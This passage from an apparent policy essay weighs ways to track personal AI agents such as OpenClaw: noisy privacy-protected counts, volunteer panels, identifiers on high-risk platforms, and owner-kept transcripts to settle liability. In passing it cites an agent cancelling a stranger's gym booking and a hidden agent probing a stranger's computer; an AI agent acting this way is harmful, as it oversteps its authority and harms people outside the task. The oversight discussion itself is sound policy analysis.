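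One reply is that a count doesn't need names. OpenClaw's planned count, for example, would use only the day and the time since the last report. Differential privacy could protect owners further by adding random noise to published totals, so that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the chance of each possible result. At a fairly strict setting, where those chances change by at most about 10%, a common type of noise would have a standard deviation of about 14. That would hardly affect a national total of 50,000, but it would hide whether a village had three agents or none.

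Adding noise to the published total doesn't protect the reports on their way to the server, so owners would still have to trust whoever collects them. Owners who don't would turn reporting off. An agent that joined the count would no longer be hidden, because it would be sending reports. The number of hidden agents could therefore fall sharply even if owners supervised their agents no better than before.

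Volunteer panels also avoid compulsion, and they can provide evidence about how agents are supervised, which an anonymous count cannot. Their volunteer bias may be acceptable for a rough national estimate, but neither a panel nor a count helps much in finding one malicious agent.

Another reply is to focus on harmful actions instead of ownership. The gym whose booking site let an OpenClaw agent cancel a stranger's reservation could fix the site without knowing how many agents exist or where their models run. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing identifiers on platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and prioritizing business use over personal use. A person whose agent sorts family photos would then have nothing to report.

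Owners could also keep the records at home and disclose the relevant part only if their agent harmed someone. OpenClaw already saves detailed transcripts. Owners can edit or delete these, but they would have a reason to keep them complete if they expected this to reduce their liability. Chan and colleagues propose that courts could count following visibility standards in an owner's favour when deciding who is liable for an agent's actions.

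This approach is weakest when the agent can reach its victim without going through a cooperating service. If a hidden agent probes a stranger's computer directly, there may be no account to suspend and no identifier to check. The victim's logs may still show an internet address, which the internet service provider may be able to link to a household. Investigators could then ask a court for access to one computer, and they would not need to have kept a list of everyone who runs an agent.
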